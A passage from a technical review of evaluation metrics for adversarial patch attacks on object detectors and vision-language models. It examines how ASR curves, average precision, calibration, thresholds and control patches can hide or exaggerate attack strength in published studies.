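The calculation fails if, at each threshold, the evaluator recalculates which objects the detector found in the clean images. Raising the threshold then removes objects from the denominator, so each remaining object counts for more.

Suppose an attack lowers one car's score from 0.90 to 0.50 and another's from 0.40 to 0.20. The mean drop is (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30.

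| Threshold range | Cars detected when clean | Of these, missed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| above 0.90 | 0 | none to count | undefined |

The area under this curve is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.50, much more than the mean drop of 0.30. The first car's drop in confidence counts double above 0.40 because the second car is no longer in the denominator. The ASR also falls from 50% to 0% as the threshold rises past 0.40, whereas a miss rate over a fixed set of objects can't fall as the threshold rises.

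Multiplying each ASR by the share of all cars detected without the attack corrects the error. That share is 1 up to a threshold of 0.40 and 0.5 from 0.40 to 0.90, so the area becomes 0.20 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.40 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.30. This works only if the attack raises no scores. This ASR excludes objects that the detector misses without the attack but finds under it, so the corrected area would count their rise in confidence as zero instead of subtracting it.

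Dividing by the number of objects detected under a control patch causes the same problem, because that number also falls as the threshold rises. Net attack success avoids the problem if both rates use the same fixed set of objects at every threshold. The area under the net curve is then the mean score under the control minus the mean score under the attack, which is the drop in confidence beyond what the control causes.

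## Why average precision can hide or exaggerate a confidence drop

Average precision (AP) depends only on the order of the scores, unlike the mean confidence drop and the ASR-threshold curve, which depend on how far each score falls. Yet Cao and colleagues found that mean AP (mAP) is the measure of digital success for almost all patch attacks designed to work across detectors.

*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) writes AP as a sum over the detector's boxes, sorted from the highest score to the lowest:

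AP = Σ over ranks i of precision(i) × Δrecall(i)

As in the earlier six-box example, each newly found object adds to AP its share of recall multiplied by the precision at its rank. The scores are used only to order the boxes, so changing them without changing the order leaves AP the same, as long as no box drops off the list. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) list this among the deficiencies of AP in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*.

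### The same AP with every pedestrian missed

Suppose a detector finds four pedestrians with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and reports two false positives at 0.40 and 0.30. All four pedestrians rank above both false positives, so AP is 1. One attack halves every score, including those of the false positives. Another lowers only the last two pedestrians' scores, to 0.35 and 0.34.

| | Clean | Every score halved | Two pedestrians lowered |
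|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence drop | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.24 |
| Pedestrians missed at 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| AP using all boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AP using boxes at 0.50 or above | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Halving the scores keeps the boxes in the same order, so AP calculated over all boxes stays at 1, although the detector misses every pedestrian at a threshold of 0.50. When the attack lowers the scores of only two pedestrians, the false positive at 0.40 ranks third, above both of them. Precision is then 3/4 at the third pedestrian and 4/5 at the fourth.

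Benchmarks usually interpolate these values, which means that they replace the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or beyond. Both pedestrians then count as 0.80:

AP = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.80 + 0.80) = 0.90

Without interpolation, AP would be 0.89. By either calculation, the attack that hides two pedestrians looks stronger than the one that hides all four.

Real attacks seldom lower the false positives along with the pedestrians. If an attack multiplies only the pedestrians' scores by 0.4, they fall to between 0.32 and 0.38, and the false positive at 0.40 outranks all of them. When m false positives outrank all n objects, and every object still has a matching box somewhere in the list, interpolated AP is:

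AP = n / (n + m)

With four pedestrians and one false positive, that gives 0.80. Without the false positive at 0.40, AP would have stayed at 1, because the false positive at 0.30 still ranks last. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that false positives ranked below the last true detection do not affect AP. The same loss of confidence can therefore lower AP a lot on a dataset with many false positives and not at all on one with few.

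This insensitivity is useful for judging defences. A defence that raised every score, including those of false positives, would increase average confidence without making the detector better at telling cars from background. Similarly, *ARMOR* reports AP beside average confidence in its main results to show how well the scores separate cars from everything else.

### Discarding low scores before computing AP

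The last row of the table shows AP after the evaluator discards all boxes with scores below 0.50. Halving every score leaves no boxes, so AP is 0. Lowering the scores of two pedestrians leaves two correct boxes, which cover half of the recall range at a precision of 1, so AP is 0.50. The attacks now rank in the same order by AP as by misses.

Discarding boxes cuts the precision-recall curve short at the recall that the detector reaches at the threshold. Precision can't exceed 1, so this truncated AP has an upper limit:

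truncated AP at t ≤ recall at t = 1 − miss rate at t

In the example, the two sides are equal because no false positive scores 0.50 or more. Truncated AP essentially counts misses and adds a penalty for false alarms.

Yong and colleagues write that earlier attack papers often truncated the precision-recall curve, for instance at 0.5 confidence, and that this may overestimate the AP drop. That is true if the aim is to measure how well the scores rank objects above background. But a system with a fixed threshold of 0.50 never uses boxes below that score, so truncated AP describes its output better than full AP does. Comparing a truncated AP in one paper with a full AP in another is misleading.

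Oksuz and colleagues proposed a different measure, the LRP error, which combines misses, false positives and badly placed boxes at one threshold. If every matched box fits perfectly, it is:

LRP error = (false positives + misses) / (true positives + false positives + misses)

At a threshold of 0.50, the error is 1 when every score is halved and 0.50 when only two pedestrians' scores are lowered. However, Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing detectors at whichever threshold gives the lowest error. For the halved scores, that error is 0, because a threshold of 0.30 keeps all four pedestrians and removes both false positives. Choosing a new threshold after the attack therefore hides the confidence drop, as full AP does.

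An evaluation described as using all boxes may still leave some out, because benchmarks limit the number of boxes per image across all classes. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect with a limit of two boxes. A detector gives two objects of class A scores of 1.0 and reports one box of class B at 0.8, which is correct 80% of the time. The limit removes the class B box, so class A has an AP of 1, class B has an AP of 0, and mAP is 0.50.

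If an attack lowered the confidence of one of the class A boxes to 0.70, the class B box would take its place in the list. Class A would then have an AP of 0.50 and class B an average AP of 0.80, which gives an mAP of 0.65. The attack would have raised the detector's mAP while making it less confident about a real object.

The effect is large only for detectors with many classes. On LVIS, a dataset with over a thousand classes, Dave and colleagues raised AP from 22.6 to 26.1 just by increasing the limit from 300 to 10,000 boxes per image. On COCO, which has 80 classes, increasing the limit from 100 to 10,000 raised AP from 37.4 to 37.5.

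AP also pools the boxes from every image in the test set. An attack that halves all the scores in some images keeps the order within each of those images but changes the order of the pooled list. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) shows the same effect without an attack. Its correction to a detector's scores keeps the order within each group of similarly sized objects. When small and large objects were pooled, AP fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because the correction also moved false positives among the small objects up the list. But the corrected scores for small and medium objects were closer to the true probability that a box was correct.

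### A lower AP without lower confidence

AP can also fall when the detector is as confident as before. Suppose a patch leaves the four pedestrians' scores unchanged but makes the detector report four people who do not exist, all with scores above 0.95. AP falls to 4/8, or 0.50. If the attack instead leaves the scores unchanged but shifts the pedestrians' predicted boxes until their IoU with the ground truth is below 0.5, AP falls to 0.

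Cao and colleagues' objection to counting badly placed boxes as successful attacks therefore also applies to mAP. They extend it to extra boxes, but it is weaker for invented objects, which could make a car brake on an empty road. In either case, a fall in mAP doesn't show that the attack lowered any confidence score.

Reporting misses and false alarms separately makes mAP easier to interpret. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) does this for an attack on detectors that use radar images. Its patch caused the detector to miss 41.3% of objects, compared with 30.4% for the next-best patch. It also caused 1.02 false alarms per image, compared with 0.67. The new patch's larger effect on mAP therefore probably reflects false alarms as well as misses.

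*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that alter the whole image and adds two measures to mAP to separate wrong labels from lost objects. The first treats all classes as a single class before computing AP, so a wrong label does not lower the score. The second is the share of real objects for which the most confident well-placed box has the right label.

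EBAD, an attack designed to change labels, reduced YOLOv3's mAP by 74.5% but its single-class AP by only 19.5%, so the detector still found most of the objects but mislabeled many of them. The OSFD attack reduced mAP by 91.3%, from 75.8 to about 7, but the share of objects found with the right label fell only to about 26%, from 85.8%. The definition of that share includes no confidence threshold, so some of those objects may have had scores too low for a deployed detector to report.

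### Why the infrared shapes barely changed AP on YOLOv3

Yong and colleagues measured both confidence and AP for their heat-blocking shapes, calculating AP from the full precision-recall curve. AP was 1.0 on the clean images of the 120 or so high-scoring pedestrians. After the attack, it was 0.9104 on YOLOv3, 0.2979 on RetinaNet (another one-stage detector) and 0.2051 on Faster R-CNN. The drop on YOLOv8 was modest, as it was on YOLOv3.

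On YOLOv3, confidence fell by about 0.72 on average, so an AP drop of 0.09 seems surprisingly small. Yong and colleagues explain that they did not truncate the precision-recall curve and that their attack mainly lowers scores without moving boxes. They add that lowering all confidences uniformly would not change AP.

In their figures, the miss rate averaged over all thresholds was at least 71.8%, so truncated AP would have averaged no more than about 0.28 over the same thresholds, far below the full AP of 0.91. Most of the pedestrians that keep full AP high would be missed at ordinary thresholds.

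The argument about uniform lowering is incomplete because the attack's loss covers only boxes associated with the targeted person. There is no reason to expect false positives elsewhere in the image to fall by the same amount. AP must have stayed high because few false positives scored above the attacked pedestrians. If all 120 pedestrians kept a matching box, 12 false positives ranked above all of those boxes would give an AP of 0.91. The same AP could also result if about 9% of the pedestrians had no matching box at any score and the rest outranked every false positive.

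The researchers also varied the patch's scale, meaning its maximum width and height relative to the person's box, and the number of Fourier terms, which controls how complex the outline can be:

| Scale | Fourier terms | Mean confidence drop | AP drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.2029 | 0.0035 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.5321 | 0.0268 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.7178 | 0.0840 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.7646 | 0.2053 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 0.7786 | 0.2473 |
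| 0.6 | 8 | 0.7043 | 0.1066 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.7762 | 0.1132 |

The default setting, a scale of 0.6 with six terms, gives an AP drop of 0.0840 here and 0.0896 in the main comparison. The paper does not explain the difference.

Up to a scale of 0.4, the attack halved the detector's confidence in pedestrians with almost no effect on AP, as rank invariance would predict. Between 0.6 and 1.0, the confidence drop grew by less than a tenth while the AP drop almost tripled. A patch with ten terms at a scale of 0.6 lowered confidence by nearly the same amount as one with six terms at a scale of 1.0, but the larger patch lowered AP more than twice as much. Increasing the number of terms from six to eight moved the two measures in opposite directions.

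Rank may explain part of this. Detectors often produce many false positives with very low scores, so once a pedestrian's score is low, a small further drop can put it below many of them. Two attacks with the same mean confidence drop can also leave different numbers of pedestrians at the bottom of the ranking.

A larger patch may also move the person's box, remove it or create new ones, which would contradict the claim that the attack hardly affects box positions. The number of false positives and the IoU of each person's best remaining box would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports neither.

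Yong and colleagues take the much larger AP drops on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN as strong evidence that the modest drop is specific to YOLO models and not a weakness of the attack. But in the patch-size tests, the largest patch cut AP by almost a quarter on YOLOv3, which suggests that the modest drop is not a fixed property of YOLO. Besides the target model, the attacks differed in their learning-rate schedules and in the maximum number of optimiser steps, which was 1,000 for the YOLO models, 1,500 for RetinaNet and 2,000 for Faster R-CNN.

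Lower confidence alone also can't explain an AP of 0.2051. If all 120 pedestrians kept a matching box, about 465 false positives, almost four per pedestrian, would have to score higher than all the matching boxes. Or about 80% of the pedestrians may have had no matching box. On Faster R-CNN, the attack also lowered scores in the first stage, which could stop the person's region from reaching the second. But RetinaNet's AP also collapsed, even though it has no such stage.

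A simpler cause could be that the detectors' software used different minimum scores. If the code for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN discarded boxes scoring below, say, 0.05, while the YOLO code kept them, the precision-recall curves for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN would be cut short and their AP would fall much further for the same loss of confidence. Readers could rule this out only if the paper stated the minimum score for each detector.

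Yong and colleagues' claim that the AP drop and the ASR-threshold curve are complementary is better supported. At the default patch size on YOLOv3, the curve shows that the attack hides most pedestrians at most thresholds, while full AP shows that their boxes still rank above nearly all the false positives.

### Two rankings of the same aerial patches

Woo and Lee report mAP beside AORR, the average percentage fall in a car's objectness. They optimised patches with and without simulated weather during training and also tested random patches. Higher AORR and lower mAP both indicate a stronger attack. All values are percentages:

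| Patch position | Patch | AORR | mAP | AORR in simulated weather | mAP in simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.22 | – | 34.15 |
| Roof | Trained without weather | 72.59 | 5.98 | 64.09 | 7.07 |
| Roof | Trained with weather | 53.76 | 4.10 | 54.44 | 6.38 |
| Roof | Random | 29.06 | 20.01 | 34.75 | 16.48 |
| Around the car | Trained without weather | 85.51 | 7.46 | 78.02 | 9.52 |
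| Around the car | Trained with weather | 79.37 | 4.93 | 71.80 | 6.57 |
| Around the car | Random | 20.65 | 27.28 | 10.73 | 18.01 |
| Two sides | Trained without weather | 67.43 | 10.85 | 62.43 | 13.50 |
| Two sides | Trained with weather | 66.46 | 5.54 | 59.36 | 12.28 |
| Two sides | Random | 15.66 | 39.65 | 28.49 | 28.86 |

Woo and Lee say that the mAP results are consistent with AORR. This is true for optimised patches compared with random ones, where every optimised patch has a higher AORR and a lower mAP than the random patch in the same position.

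AORR and mAP rank the optimised patches differently. On the roof, training without weather gives an AORR of 72.59% and an mAP of 5.98%, while training with weather gives 53.76% and 4.10%. The patch trained without weather is therefore better by AORR but worse by mAP. The same reversal occurs in all six comparisons, which cover three patch positions and two test conditions.

Two of the paper's conclusions depend on this choice of measure. Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather does not improve training, but when measured by mAP, it helped every time. They also call the pattern around the car the most effective in digital tests, but the roof patch has the lower mAP under both training methods and in both test conditions.

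The mAP results are not strong evidence for the opposite conclusions. The six comparisons involve only three pairs of patches, each tested twice, and some differences are small, such as 7.07% versus 6.38% for the roof patches in simulated weather. All the optimised patches also bring mAP close to its minimum of zero, which leaves little room for differences between them. Repeating the optimisation from several random starts would show whether the order is stable.

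In simulated weather, random strips around the car lowered objectness by only 10.73% but cut mAP by almost half, from 34.15% to 18.01%. So small a drop in confidence could do this by itself only if many false positives scored just below the cars. The strips may instead have produced new false positives or shifted the cars' boxes. Woo and Lee note that changes in localisation can affect mAP, but they do not count false positives or misses.

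In the original experiment, Du and colleagues found by both AP and AORR that training without simulated weather produced stronger patches and that, on Side Street, the pattern around the car worked better than the roof patch. Woo and Lee's digital tests reproduced these rankings by AORR but not by mAP. The physical results are the same in both papers and can't show which training method is better, because Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without simulated weather.

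## Comparing results across detectors and object classes

Du and colleagues compared their patches on one detector and one class, cars, so all the scores were on the same scale. Scores from different detectors or for different classes may not share a scale. For example, boxes scored 0.70 can be nearly always right in one detector and wrong half the time in another.

### What a score means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often its boxes are right. Out of 100 boxes with a score of 0.3, for example, about 30 should be correct, as *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) explains. In symbols:

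Pr(box is correct | score = s) = s

An image classifier's prediction is correct if the label is right. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) replaces accuracy with precision for detectors, so a box must also overlap an object enough to count as correct. The same detector can therefore be calibrated at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and overconfident at 0.75, where fewer of its boxes are correct.

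*Beyond Classification* (2023) describes a second definition of calibration, in which the score must match the combined quality of classification and localisation. Suppose 80 of 100 boxes with a score of 0.60 match an object, and those 80 have an average IoU of 0.75. The detector is underconfident if judged by its precision of 0.80 alone, but perfectly calibrated if the evaluator multiplies precision by average IoU, since 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

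To measure calibration, evaluators sort boxes into bins by score and compare each bin's precision with its mean score:

calibration error = Σ over bins of (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |precision − mean score|

*Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) reports an error of 17.8% for a version of Faster R-CNN on COCO and 10.8% for the closely related Mask R-CNN on street scenes. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) found that Faster R-CNN was overconfident on COCO, meaning its scores were higher than its precision.

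The mismatch has practical effects even without an attack. Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues (2023), in *MoCaE*, combined several detectors and found that the combination often did worse than expected, because the most confident detector dominated the result even when it was not the most accurate.

### One drop of 0.2 in two detectors

The training loss is one reason why scores differ. Ordinary cross-entropy adds −log(p) to the loss when the network gives probability p to the right answer. RetinaNet trains with focal loss, which multiplies that term by a factor that shrinks as p rises, so that easy examples count for little. With the usual exponent of 2:

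focal loss = −(1 − p)² × log(p)

For boxes that are right 90% of the time, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the network scores them 0.90, but the average focal loss is lowest at about 0.69. The table shows what happens when an attack lowers the score of one such box by 0.20 in two idealised detectors, one trained to the exact minimum of each loss.

| | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
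| Clean score | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Clean boxes with that score that are right | 90% | 90% |
| Attacked score | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Clean boxes with that score that are right | 70% | 47% |
| Reported at a threshold of 0.50? | yes | no |

Both detectors gave the object the same clean score, and a score of 0.50 means the same in both, but the same drop causes a miss in only one of them. Dividing the drop by the distance between the clean score and the threshold makes the difference clear. The drop was half of that distance in the first detector (0.20 / 0.40) and slightly more than all of it in the second (0.20 / 0.19).

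The mean confidence drop depends on the scale of a detector's scores. Suppose an evaluator replaced each of the second detector's scores with the share of boxes at that score that are correct. The drop from 0.69 to 0.49 would become a drop from 0.90 to 0.47, more than twice as large, although neither the attack nor the list of reported boxes has changed. The misses would stay the same if the evaluator converted the threshold too, and AP would stay the same because the conversion keeps the boxes in the same order.

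A converted score of 0.47 means that 47% of boxes with the same original score were correct on clean images. It does not give the chance that a box around a person wearing a patch is correct, because the person is still there however low the score falls. The calibration error also covers only the boxes that a detector outputs, so it ignores missed objects. If a patch removed half of the correct boxes and half of the wrong ones at every score, the calibration error would not change. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) lists this neglect of missed objects among the flaws that Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues found in the usual evaluation in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*.

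A single conversion for a whole detector may also be too coarse. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that calibration error depends on box properties such as position and size. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) recommends assessing each class separately.

### Choosing comparable thresholds

According to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), evaluations commonly fix the confidence threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5. Using the same threshold for every detector can make the comparison unfair, because one detector may raise few false alarms at that value while another already misses many objects on clean images.

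The alternative is to choose each threshold by what it does. In their tests with printed posters, Wu and colleagues used a cut-off of zero for YOLOv2, presumably on its raw score. For every other detector they chose the threshold with the best F1 score on clean images. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two detectors set to the thresholds that give their best F1 can still have different miss rates without a patch, so the evaluator needs to report those miss rates too. The evaluator can instead set the thresholds so that both detectors produce the same number of false alarms per clean image, which is probably better when the detectors are candidates for the same job.

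*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that tuned a threshold for each class on images like the training data, then applied it to different images. It points out that such thresholds do not guarantee a miss rate on the new images.

### Eleven models with one test

In the most direct comparison of different kinds of model, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven of them on people:

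- YOLO11s, YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 have a fixed list of classes. The attack minimises the highest "person" score.
- YOLO-World and two sizes of Grounding DINO find whatever a text prompt names. Their score is the similarity between an image region and the text "person", and the attack minimises the highest similarity.
- Five small vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a written request, answer with the coordinates of a box and no score. The attack minimises the likelihood of the token that starts the box.

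The researchers optimised a separate patch for each model, with full access to its weights, on 1,324 images that each showed one person. They tested each patch on 331 similar images and on 999 images from Waymo's self-driving cars. They added each patch digitally at the centre of the person and made its sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

The control was a plain gray patch the same size as the adversarial patch. The conditional attack success rate (cASR) considers only images in which the model still finds the person behind the gray patch, with an IoU of at least 0.5, and is the share of those images in which the adversarial patch makes the model fail. Liang and colleagues argue that the control matters most for models that draw tight boxes. When a patch covers the middle of a person, a tight box loses overlap sooner than a loose one, so a raw success rate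 would penalise a model for drawing tight boxes.

Because of the control, each model also has its own set of test images. On the Waymo images, InternVL3-2B found 27.6% of people (about 276) when there was no patch, but its control set contained 305, so the gray patch must have helped it find some people it had otherwise missed. Using only the images on which all eleven models pass the control would give them the same test set, but a smaller one.

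At each family's usual thresholds, the detectors' cASR ranged from 18.2% to 78.3% and the VLMs' from 9.2% to 57.7%. The ranking also depended on the images. Moving to the Waymo images lowered the cASR of YOLO26s from 65.3% to 38.7% and raised that of RT-DETRv2 from 61.9% to 80.4%.

### Deep suppression and shallow drops

Liang and colleagues also tested the six detectors at other thresholds:

| Detector | cASR at 0.1 | cASR at the usual threshold | cASR at the highest threshold tested |
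|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% (0.5) | 83.8% (0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% (0.5) | 67.9% (0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (0.5) | 68.6% (0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% (0.3) | 23.1% (0.4) |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% (0.3) | 81.2% (0.4) |
| Grounding DINO Base | 3.6% | 54.9% (0.3) | 77.4% (0.4) |

Over a fixed set of images, a miss rate cannot fall as the confidence threshold rises, so only the size of the increase in each row is informative. The researchers nevertheless take the increase in every row as a sign that tasks with stricter confidence requirements are more vulnerable.

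For YOLO11s, the patch pushed the score of every well-placed box below 0.1 in about two thirds of the images, so lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would undo only one in seven of its failures. For Grounding DINO Base, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 would undo 93% of them. In about 74% of its images, the best well-placed box scored between 0.1 and 0.4, so most of its failures missed the threshold by a small margin.

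YOLO26s and Grounding DINO Tiny look almost equally vulnerable at their usual thresholds (65.3% and 63.6%), but at a threshold of 0.1 the rates are 40.7% and 4.5%. Not every detector that takes text prompts shows the shallow drop in confidence seen in Grounding DINO Tiny. YOLO-World had few failures, but about 60% of them persisted at 0.1.

These figures give the scores after the attack but not the size of the drop. If Grounding DINO gives an ordinary person a score of 0.45, a fall to 0.25 is a drop of nearly half. Liang and colleagues do not report the clean scores needed to calculate the drop. The subtractions are also valid only if the same set of images was used at each threshold, which the paper does not make clear.

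A confidence threshold of 0.1 may be too low to use in practice. A detector outputs more boxes at that threshold, and the test counts the person as detected if any box overlaps them enough. Counting false alarms at each threshold would show how much of Grounding DINO's apparent robustness at 0.1 an operator could use.

### Models that output boxes without scores

The five VLMs have no confidence drop to measure and no threshold to vary. Liang and colleagues instead divided the failures of all the models into three kinds. In an omission, the model outputs no valid box. In a substitution, the box overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.5. In a displacement, the box lands on neither the person nor the patch.

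The first number in each cell below is for the 331 test images and the second for the Waymo images:

| Model | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3% / 86.1% | 72.8% / 81.5% | 0% / 0% | 5.5% / 4.6% |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9% / 40.2% | 29.9% / 1.4% | 10.7% / 18.0% | 14.3% / 20.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% / 35.4% | 56.7% / 4.6% | 0% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 29.5% |
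| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% / 39.7% | 0% / 0% | 1.5% / 0.9% | 18.7% / 38.8% |

InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special token. An attack that makes this token unlikely removes the box, much as a low score does in a detector. Qwen3-VL-2B and two other VLMs write the coordinates as ordinary text and almost always produce some box, so an attack on them can succeed only by making the box's position wrong. These three had the lowest failure rates of the five, but that may partly be because the attack lowered the likelihood of the target's box and never optimised for a wrong position.

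For free-text models, the overlap criterion replaces the confidence threshold. Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-VL-2B's cASR from 20.1% to 95.6%, with no omissions at any setting. InternVL3-2B's cASR rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%, because a missing box counts as a failure at every IoU threshold. A curve of failures against IoU therefore describes a free-text model better than a single success rate.

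The wording of the prompt is also a test condition that can affect the failure rate. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on 9.2% of images under the prompt used to train the patch and on 42.7% when asked to "identify the person". InternVL3-2B's failure rate instead fell from 57.7% to as little as 28.0% when the prompt changed.

The Waymo column shows that the kind of failure can change with the scene. Grounding DINO Base had mostly omissions or displaced boxes on the first set but almost no omissions on the second. Its cASR of 40.2% on the second set is weak evidence of lost confidence, because in nearly all of those failures the detector still reported a "person" box above the threshold somewhere in the image.

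### Patches tested on other detectors

Liang and colleagues used a separate patch for each model. Testing one patch on several detectors measures something different, because the result depends both on each detector's weaknesses and on how similar those weaknesses are to those of the model used to optimise the patch.

Wu and colleagues measured such transfer between four detectors, all looking for people. R50-C4 and R50-FPN are versions of Faster R-CNN. The values are AP, so lower ones mean a stronger attack:

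| Patch | On R50-C4 | On R50-FPN | On YOLOv2 | On YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain gray | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Trained on R50-C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Trained on R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The R50-C4 patch lowered YOLOv3's AP by 24 points, but a gray patch lowered it by 16, so two thirds of the apparent transfer could come from just covering the person. For the YOLOv2 patch, that share was a quarter.

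A patch trained on another detector can be stronger than one trained on the target. For example, the YOLOv2 patch did more damage to R50-FPN than R50-FPN's own patch did. Ranking detectors by their results against their own patches therefore mixes each detector's robustness with how well its patch was optimised. Reporting the strongest result from several patches for each detector would reduce this problem.

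Which detector is most vulnerable can also depend on the kind of physical test. FCOS, which Wu and colleagues never used to train their patterns, was the most vulnerable detector when the patterns were printed on posters, but it resisted the same kind of patterns on clothing. They suggest this is because shirts look more like the clothes in FCOS's training images than posters do.

### How much class transfer is just covering

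Wu and colleagues also trained patches to hide people, horses and buses, and placed each on all 20 object classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset. They concluded that a patch trained on one class suppresses many others, and included the gray patch to rule out covering as the cause. Their AP values support that only in part:

| Patch | Person | Horse | Bus | Aeroplane | TV monitor | Mean of 20 classes |
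|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.9 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Plain gray | 35.8 | 22.7 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 61.8 | 18.0 |
| Trained on people | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| Trained on horses | 16.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| Trained on buses | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 3.1 | 29.5 | 14.5 |

The person patch lowered AP more than a plain gray patch did on all 20 classes. The difference was almost 50 points on monitors, where gray had little effect, but only one point on aeroplanes, where gray alone removed nearly all of the AP. Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch transfers well because people appear alongside most other objects.

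The horse patch did worse than gray on half of the classes, including horses. Gray accounts for 97% of the drop in mean AP from 75.4 (clean) to 15.9 (horse patch), so the size of that drop is not good evidence of strong transfer.

### Traffic signs of different sizes

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built *REAP*, a benchmark that digitally places patches on more than 14,000 road signs in real street photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. They trained one patch per sign type and counted an attack as successful if the detector found the clean sign but missed or misclassified the patched one.

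One version of the benchmark groups the signs into 11 types by shape and size. Every patch was 10 inches (254 mm) square, so it covered a much larger share of small signs than of large ones. The appendix to *REAP* gives the sizes, counts and success rates below. The shares covered are calculated from those sizes, assuming that the size given for a diamond is the length of its side. DINO here is a transformer detector that doesn't use text prompts.

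| Sign type | Size (mm) | Signs | Share covered | ASR, Faster R-CNN | ASR, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | 600 × 600 | 317 | 18% | 89.1% | 61.0% |
| Square | 600 × 600 | 1,075 | 18% | 80.1% | 92.3% |
| Triangle | 900 × 789 | 636 | 18% | 65.7% | 11.1% |
| Small rectangle | 458 × 610 | 715 | 23% | 62.0% | 49.5% |
| Medium rectangle | 762 × 915 | 544 | 9% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| Octagon | 915 × 915 | 637 | 9% | 27.7% | 2.0% |
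| Circle | 750 × 750 | 7,971 | 15% | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| Pentagon | 915 × 915 | 133 | – | 26.0% | 18.1% |
| Large rectangle | 915 × 1,220 | 361 | 6% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| Large diamond | 915 × 915 | 1,435 | 8% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| Upside-down triangle | 1,220 × 1,072 | 824 | 10% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

Patch coverage explains much of the spread in failure rates. Small and large diamonds have the same shape, but the patch covers 2.3 times as large a fraction of the small one, and Faster R-CNN's failure rate is 89.1% on the small diamond and 6.1% on the large one. The failure rates for the three rectangles also follow the order of their coverage.

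An object class that is vulnerable in one detector need not be vulnerable in another. With about 18% of the sign covered, DINO failed on 92.3% of squares but only 11.1% of triangles. With 9% to 10% covered, Faster R-CNN failed on 34.0% of medium rectangles and 3.8% of upside-down triangles. Although DINO is more robust than Faster R-CNN on average, it is weaker on squares.

Wrong labels may account for some of the successful attacks on small diamond signs. If the patch makes a detector label a small diamond as a large one, the benchmark counts the attack as a success, even though the box and its confidence may be unaffected. In a separate test with patches that covered the whole sign, Hingun and colleagues found that a specially trained DINO completely confused sign types that differed only in size.

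The success rates have no unoptimised control patch for comparison, so they also include the effect of simply covering part of the sign. Indirect evidence suggests that the visible part is often enough for detection. After training on attacked images, Faster R-CNN failed on only 3.6% of small diamonds. But that training may have taught it to cope with covered signs, so the result does not show how the ordinary Faster R-CNN would handle a gray square.

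More artificial images would have hidden these differences. When Hingun and colleagues pasted drawings of signs onto street scenes, Faster R-CNN's average failure rate was 73.1% instead of 39.2%. The rate rose from 27.7% to 97.5% for octagons and from 26.2% to 98.8% for circles, close to the 100% for squares.

### Separating class from size and clean confidence

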